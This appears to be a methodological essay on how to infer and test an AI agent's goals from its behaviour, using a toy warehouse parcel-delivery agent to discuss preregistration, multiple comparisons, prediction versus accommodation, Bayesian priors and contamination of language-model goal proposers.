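| Situation | Most value | Least travel | Empty loading bay | Most value, avoiding the cold store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable parcel on a near shelf, cheap one in the bay, further away | valuable | valuable | cheap | valuable |
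| Valuable parcel on a far shelf, cheap one in the bay, nearby | valuable | cheap | cheap | valuable |
| Valuable parcel in the bay, far away, cheap one on a near shelf | valuable | cheap | valuable | valuable |
| Valuable parcel in the cold store, nearby, cheap one in the bay, further away | valuable | valuable | cheap | cheap |

Any two goals disagree in at least one row, so at most one can succeed.

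A wrong goal can easily beat the coin-toss baseline, so a better baseline for "no stable goal" is an agent with four unrelated habits. In each kind of situation, it sends the valuable parcel at some fixed rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The number of times it sends that parcel in 20 choices is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A given goal correctly predicts 16 or more of the 20 choices in one kind of situation with probability 5/21, and does so in all four with probability (5/21)⁴, or 0.0032. The chance that any of the four goals meets this standard is about 1.3 per cent. An agent that really follows one of the goals nine times in ten meets it 84 per cent of the time, so a failure is some evidence against all four goals but not proof.

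The registration has to include the discarded proposals because one of them will probably fit whatever the agent does. With two parcels and four kinds of situation, there are only 16 possible patterns of predictions, and 300 goals may well cover most of them. If the agent follows a consistent pattern that none of the four goals predicted, any discarded goal that matches it is a new hypothesis and needs a new test.

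Even if the loading-bay goal succeeds, another goal with the same predictions, such as keeping the lane beside the bay clear, is still possible.

Registration doesn't fix a bad set of candidate goals. If the proposer had never thought of the loading bay, the other three goals would probably all have failed, which would at least have shown that something was missing. But if the valuable parcel had been in the bay in every new situation, "deliver the most value" could have passed a properly registered test.

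*HBEE* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. In its simulation, language models played members of a group that included a mole. The registered prediction was that the others would suspect the mole more, but they suspected the mole less. Registration kept the hypothesis from being quietly changed, but it could not show that real people would behave like the simulated ones.

### Private runs before registration

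A researcher could run the whole test privately, see which goal succeeds, and then register that goal as a prediction. Vaccaro tries to prevent this by requiring the pilot history and a statement that data collection has not begun. People can lie about both, though sharing the complete logs makes lying riskier.

An outside registry helps establish the date of a registration. *The Quine Test* (2026), which examines how well descriptions of a language model capture its choices, and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) disclose that their registrations are files in the project's own repository. A reader who trusts the researchers can see the intended order of events from such files, but the researchers control the repository and could leave out a registration that failed.

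Someone could also register many predictions and mention only the successful one. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and another registry, OSF, eventually makes every registration public, but that helps only if somebody looks for the unmentioned ones. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which studies the motives that language models ascribe to people, is a better example. It reports two registrations, including the first, in which one hypothesis was not supported and the other proved uninformative.

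In the warehouse registration, the lottery number keeps the researcher from knowing the 80 choices in advance. The researcher could still have run the script privately with other numbers and chosen four kinds of situation in which a favourite goal does well. The test would then measure that goal's accuracy fairly in those four kinds, but the result would be a poor guide to its accuracy in other kinds.

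Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests having a second party choose the tests. In one version, a regulator builds new tests, describes them to the developer of an AI model, and asks the developer to predict the results in a monitored setting where the developer cannot run the model. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results. This makes it much harder to rehearse the tests privately, but it requires an independent tester with access to the agent. Chan also acknowledges that running more tests might be more useful, and that people may be too bad at such predictions for the scores to mean much.

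### When the agent changes

An agent may change between registration and test. Vaccaro notes that providers sometimes alter a language model without changing its name. Saving a copy solves this if the weights are available, but an outside researcher who reaches the agent through a company's servers can only record the date, which doesn't ensure that the agent stays the same.

The registration can at least list which changes are acceptable. The registration for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the first replication run and required the work to stop after any later change. For the warehouse agent, the rule might be to repeat the test on each new version, using the same predictions and 80 newly drawn choices, and to report every result. If the loading-bay goal succeeded on the old version and failed on the new one, the first result would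 still hold for the old version.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use frequent model releases to guard against researchers who label data with language models and adjust the prompt until they get the result they want. Under their protocol, the researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher can't adjust the prompt to that model in advance because it doesn't exist yet. The median wait in their study was about ten days.

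Researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the answer should be none. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, where the answer should be yes about half the time. When a set-up gave a false result on one model, it did not give one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In the part the researchers had registered themselves, the false result did not recur in 6 of 7 cases.

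Luck could account for much of the diet result. A false result required choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100, which random guessing would do 31 per cent of the time. About 69 per cent of such lucky results would therefore disappear in any independent repeat, with or without a new model, which is close to the observed 73 per cent. The protocol would still help, because the researcher has to commit before seeing the new data.

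The protocol is limited in a more basic way when applied to goals, because the next model is a different agent and may have a different goal. A failed loading-bay prediction on the next release would be no evidence about the present agent. The protocol is better suited to testing a *method* of inferring goals. A researcher could register the proposer, the interpreter and the rule for success now, then have someone else plant a goal in the next model released and see whether the method finds it.

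## Does it matter that a goal was proposed after the behaviour was seen?

Registration is worthwhile only if it matters when a goal was written down, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". How far Burnham and Anderson's advice applies to a machine search depends on whether the timing matters. If behaviour gives less support to a goal proposed after it was seen, then a log gives less support to most of the goals a language model proposes from reading it. Otherwise, the researcher can let the model read all the data before it proposes goals.

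Two laboratories could study the same warehouse agent and propose the same goal for it, "deliver the most value, but stay out of the cold store". In the first, an expert writes the goal before the agent has made any choices, because training penalised the agent each time it opened the cold store. In the second, nobody knows about the penalty, and a language model writes the goal after reading the twenty logged choices. In both laboratories, the goal predicts 19 of the 20 choices and, with an error rate of 0.1, makes the log 9 times as probable as the plain goal "deliver the most value" does.

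### Timing as a warning sign

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends the common belief that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes his thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person's forecast of the last toss more. Maher argues that this person evidently has a reliable method, since 99 correct guesses are very unlikely to be luck. The same inference is weaker for a proposer that writes 300 goals, since one of them may well match a short record of behaviour by luck.

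The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses simply alternate between heads and tails. We then trust both forecasts about equally, because the pattern is coherent however somebody found it. When a forecast was made matters if the sequence looks arbitrary. By the same reasoning, "deliver the most value" loses little credibility if it is proposed after the behaviour was seen. A goal with separate exceptions for the cold store and for fragile parcels loses more, because evidence for one exception doesn't support the other.

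Few philosophers now think that timing matters in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that if it did, the support for a hypothesis would depend on how the hypothesis arose, and no current theory of evidence explains why it should. More philosophers think that timing is a sign of something else that matters.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that building a theory around known data is bad practice only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If the two theories are the same, or if we can compute and compare their AIC scores, knowing which data each was built on gives us no further reason to prefer either. If we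 know neither the theories nor the methods used to build them, Penny's successful predictions are a reason to trust her theory more, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the rest of the data.

Taken literally, this makes the two laboratories equal, since they have the same goal. But AIC doesn't penalize exceptions, so it misses the flexibility that Hitchcock and Sober worry about. The goal's history is therefore one of the few signs of overfitting a reader has.

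Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, show how much it can matter whether a single formula was chosen before or after the data were seen. They simulated ten million data sets of 100 noisy points, found the best cubic curve for each, and scored that curve as if it had no fitted numbers. On the scale used here, where a model's score is log L − K (AIC divided by −2), the score was too high by 4.0 on average, one unit for each of the four fitted coefficients.

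They then took a curve fixed without looking at the simulated data, and picked out the data sets in which the best cubic happened to be close to it. The score was too high by only 0.43, and the curve led the whole cubic family by 3.2, so most of its lead was real. But they had chosen this curve because it was close to the truth. Similarly, a reason an expert gives in advance helps only if it is a good one.

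The reliability of a score depends on the procedure that produced it, so it matters whether the goal was proposed before or after the behaviour was seen. An expert who chose a goal before seeing the log would have scored the same goal on a different log, whereas a language model that wrote its goal after reading the log would have written a different goal if the log had been different. Fatollahi and Alishahi make this comparison in reply to the objection that the two cases differ only in a historical fact, which can't change how good a score is.

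### Priors that count the candidates

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Somebody who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually already has some reason for it, and the extra support comes from that reason, not from when the hypothesis was proposed. In the warehouse, the reason is the charge for opening the cold store. Once the second laboratory learns about the charge, the language model's goal has the same support as the expert's.

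Building a hypothesis from the data can also be sound. In an example by the philosopher Colin Howson, somebody draws many tickets from an urn, notes the share that are black, and proposes that about the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this proposal well, even though it was based on them. Estimating the warehouse agent's error rate from its log is sound for the same reason, but there is much more freedom in choosing an exception clause.

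Bayesians put the correction for such choices into the prior. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, show that giving every model the same prior probability provides no correction. The complexity penalty in Bayesian likelihoods doesn't provide one either, because the comparison between two models doesn't depend on how many others were tried. They instead divide the prior probability equally among the possible numbers of variables, then divide each share equally among the models of that size.

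They tested both priors on a simulated regression with ten real variables and a growing number of useless ones. With 90 useless variables, the equal prior accepted 10 of them and the alternative accepted none. But the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Under the alternative prior, the probability that one real effect of moderate size belonged in the model fell from 96 per cent with one useless variable to 22 per cent with 90.

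A goal with optional exceptions has the same structure as a regression with optional variables. Suppose that 30 exceptions are possible. With equal priors, the goal with exceptions for both the cold store and fragile parcels, which predicts all 20 choices, beats the plain goal by 81 to 1. Under Scott and Berger's prior, each goal with one exception starts 30 times less probable than the plain goal, and each goal with two exceptions 435 times less. The plain goal then beats the cold-store goal by 30/9, or 3.3 to 1, and the goal with both exceptions by 435/81, or 5.4 to 1. The expert, who knows about the charge, might initially consider the cold-store goal half as probable as the plain one. After taking the log into account, the expert would favour the cold-store goal by 4.5 to 1.

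Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that the multiple comparisons problem can disappear in a multilevel model, which estimates all the comparisons together. In a 2008 draft of the paper, they explain that such a model moves the estimates towards each other, whereas classical corrections usually leave each estimate in place and widen its margin of error. Gelman (2017) therefore recommends analysing every comparison instead of picking out two or three and adjusting their p-values.

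For a list of goals, a simple version would estimate each goal's true rate of correct predictions as

average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (measured rate − average)

where σ² is the variance that chance alone would produce and τ² is the estimated real variance between goals. If 300 useless goals each face 40 random choices, their rates vary about as much as chance predicts, so τ² is close to zero. The winner's rate of 29 in 40, or 0.725, falls back to nearly 0.5.

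This version assumes that the goals' true rates follow a bell curve, which suits candidates that differ by degrees. A goal search is more likely to contain one right answer and 299 wrong ones. If the right goal matched 36 of the 40 choices, the variance in true rates across the list would still be tiny, and the formula would reduce the goal's estimated rate from 0.90 to about 0.53. A prior under which most goals are useless and one or two are very good would avoid this. The shape of the prior matters as much as the size of the penalty, and *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) assumes that both the prior and the model of the data are correct.

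Gelman's *In one of life's horrible ironies* (2014) discusses his paper with Hill and Yajima alongside one he wrote with Eric Loken about how multiple comparisons can mislead even when the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance and wasn't fishing for results. The expert in the first laboratory could still decide, after seeing the log, whether a parcel at the cold-store door counts as inside. Dellsén adds that someone who already has a hypothesis may be tempted to alter the data to fit it. A goal written after the log was complete can't have tempted anyone in this way.

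### Whether a machine's list can count as prior

Nobody has a list of the 30 possible exceptions. A language model can write an exception about anything it can describe, so the prior has to come from somewhere else.

The simplest substitute for a goal's prior probability is one divided by the number of goals the proposer wrote, which is how the winner's ratio of 62 became 62/300. But if the researcher had asked for 3,000 goals, the same goal would have started with a tenth of the probability, although nothing about the agent had changed. The researcher could instead ask the language model for goals many times without showing it the log, and use the share of lists that include each goal. But this would measure how often such goals come up in the text the model learned from, which may have little to do with how often training produces them in agents.

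It would be better to have the proposer's track record. Suppose other people planted known goals in 100 test agents, and the proposer's list of 300 included the right goal for 60 of them. We could then assign a prior of about 0.6 to the list as a whole and 0.4 to "none of these". If nothing distinguished the 300 goals, each would get 0.002. We would be measuring the method's reliability instead of inferring it, as Maher does. The estimate depends on the test agents resembling the real one, and in AuditBench the success rate of automated auditors varied greatly with how the researchers had trained their targets.

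Fatollahi and Alishahi propose that a candidate belongs in the set only if there is a positive reason to consider it, independent of the current data. They describe two ways to break this rule, building a candidate from the data and adding candidates that nobody has a reason to consider. A language model that hasn't read the log doesn't build goals from the data, but when it writes 300 goals, it may well include some that nobody has a reason to consider. It can also write a plausible justification for any goal on request, so a justification alone doesn't meet the requirement.

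A reasonable test is whether somebody can check the reason for proposing a goal without looking at the behaviour. The charge for opening the cold store passes because it is in the training records regardless of what the agent did. A goal with such a reason can count as prior in Burnham and Anderson's sense, even if a machine wrote it. The other goals on an uninformed list are prior only in that they were written before the behaviour was seen, and the researcher still has to correct for how many there are.

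### Free search and a fresh test

A researcher can avoid most of this argument by collecting new behaviour. Fatollahi and Alishahi agree that if somebody builds a model on one data set and scores it on another, the score is unbiased. The proposer can then read the log, revise its goals a thousand times and copy ideas from anywhere, on a few conditions:

- The researcher fixes the goal, the error rate and the interpreter's reading of the goal before the fresh choices exist.
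- Nobody uses the fresh choices to write, revise or select a goal.
- The researcher tests one finished goal, or corrects for the number of finalists.
- The fresh choices separate the goal from its serious rivals, including rivals that the proposer didn't think of, as far as anyone can arrange that.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If, in every fresh choice, the valuable parcel were in the cold store and the cheap one were in the loading bay that the agent is trying to empty, the cold-store goal would pass even though it is wrong.

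Suppose instead that the cheap parcel is on an ordinary shelf, and that the agent sends it in three fresh choices out of three. Each choice favours the cold-store goal over the plain one by 9 to 1, so together they favour it by 729 to 1. The approaches then give these odds for the cold-store goal against the plain goal:

| Approach | Expert's goal, after the log | Language model's goal, after the log | Language model's goal, after three fresh choices |
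|---|---|---|---|
| Timing as a sign of overfitting | 9 to 1 for | less than 9 to 1, by an unknown amount | about 729 to 1 for |
| Prior and data | 4.5 to 1 for | 3.3 to 1 against | 219 to 1 for |
| Fresh test only | 9 to 1 for | no evidence yet | 729 to 1 for |

(Only the second row includes prior odds. In its last two columns, nobody knows about the charge.)

The expert's goal does well in the first column on every approach. For someone who relies on fresh tests, this is because the expert wrote the goal before seeing the log, so the log counts as a fresh test. The language model's goal gets three different verdicts after the log, but the verdicts agree after three fresh choices.

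The Bayesian calculation and the fresh test still give different odds when fresh behaviour is scarce. After only one favourable choice, the Bayesian odds for the language model's goal are 2.7 to 1, while the fresh test alone gives 9 to 1. If the cold store is by the north wall, "avoid the north wall" does just as well on the fresh test, so only a prior, or another test with a parcel elsewhere along that wall, can distinguish the two goals.

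### A proposer that has read about the agent

Suppose the company had published the warehouse log and the language model's training data included it. A researcher asks the model for a list of goals without showing it the log, and the cold-store exception comes near the top. The list may reflect the log, even though the prompt contains no behaviour and the list predates the researcher's analysis.

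A similar problem arises with human theorists. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, but philosophers usually count the orbit as a successful prediction of his theory because he seemingly didn't use it to build the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the cautious reply that a theorist who knew a result may have unconsciously tailored the theory to it. On that view, the safest rule is to assume the theorist used everything they knew. For a language model, this means assuming it used everything published before its training ended. A developer can search the training data for the log itself, but could easily miss a forum post that paraphrases it.

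The philosopher John Worrall asks whether the data were *needed* to reach the theory, not whether anyone used them. In the first laboratory they weren't, because the expert reached the cold-store goal from the training charge. Without an expert, the researcher could give the same request to an older language model whose training ended before the company published the log. If the cold-store goal appears about as often, the log probably wasn't needed. If it doesn't appear, the log may have been needed, or the older model may be less capable. No study seems to have measured how much such contamination affects lists of candidate goals.

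For a Bayesian, the danger is counting the same evidence twice. Before the log, the odds of the cold-store goal against the plain one were 1 to 30. The log multiplies these odds by 9, giving 9 to 30. Suppose the language model has already taken full account of the log, so that its lists reflect odds of 9 to 30. A researcher who uses those odds as the prior and then scores the goals on the same log multiplies by 9 again. The result is 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1 in favour of the cold-store goal, when the correct odds are 3.3 to 1 against it.

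The same list of candidate goals would be a good prior for new behaviour, because it reflects what the old behaviour showed. Contamination from the published log therefore doesn't harm a test on new behaviour, and may improve the goals being tested. The new situations have to differ from the published ones, because an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation would otherwise only repeat the log. The interpreter also needs checking, since a language model that has memorised the log may interpret a vague goal in whatever way fits the log.

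On all three approaches, the published log does not independently test this list. The approaches differ again if the company has retired the agent and nobody can collect new behaviour. A researcher who accepts only fresh tests can't say anything about the cold-store goal, and one who treats timing as a warning sign will distrust it without knowing how much to discount it. A Bayesian can still calculate odds, using the training records or an older model's lists for the prior, but the odds will depend heavily on that prior, which nobody can check against the agent.
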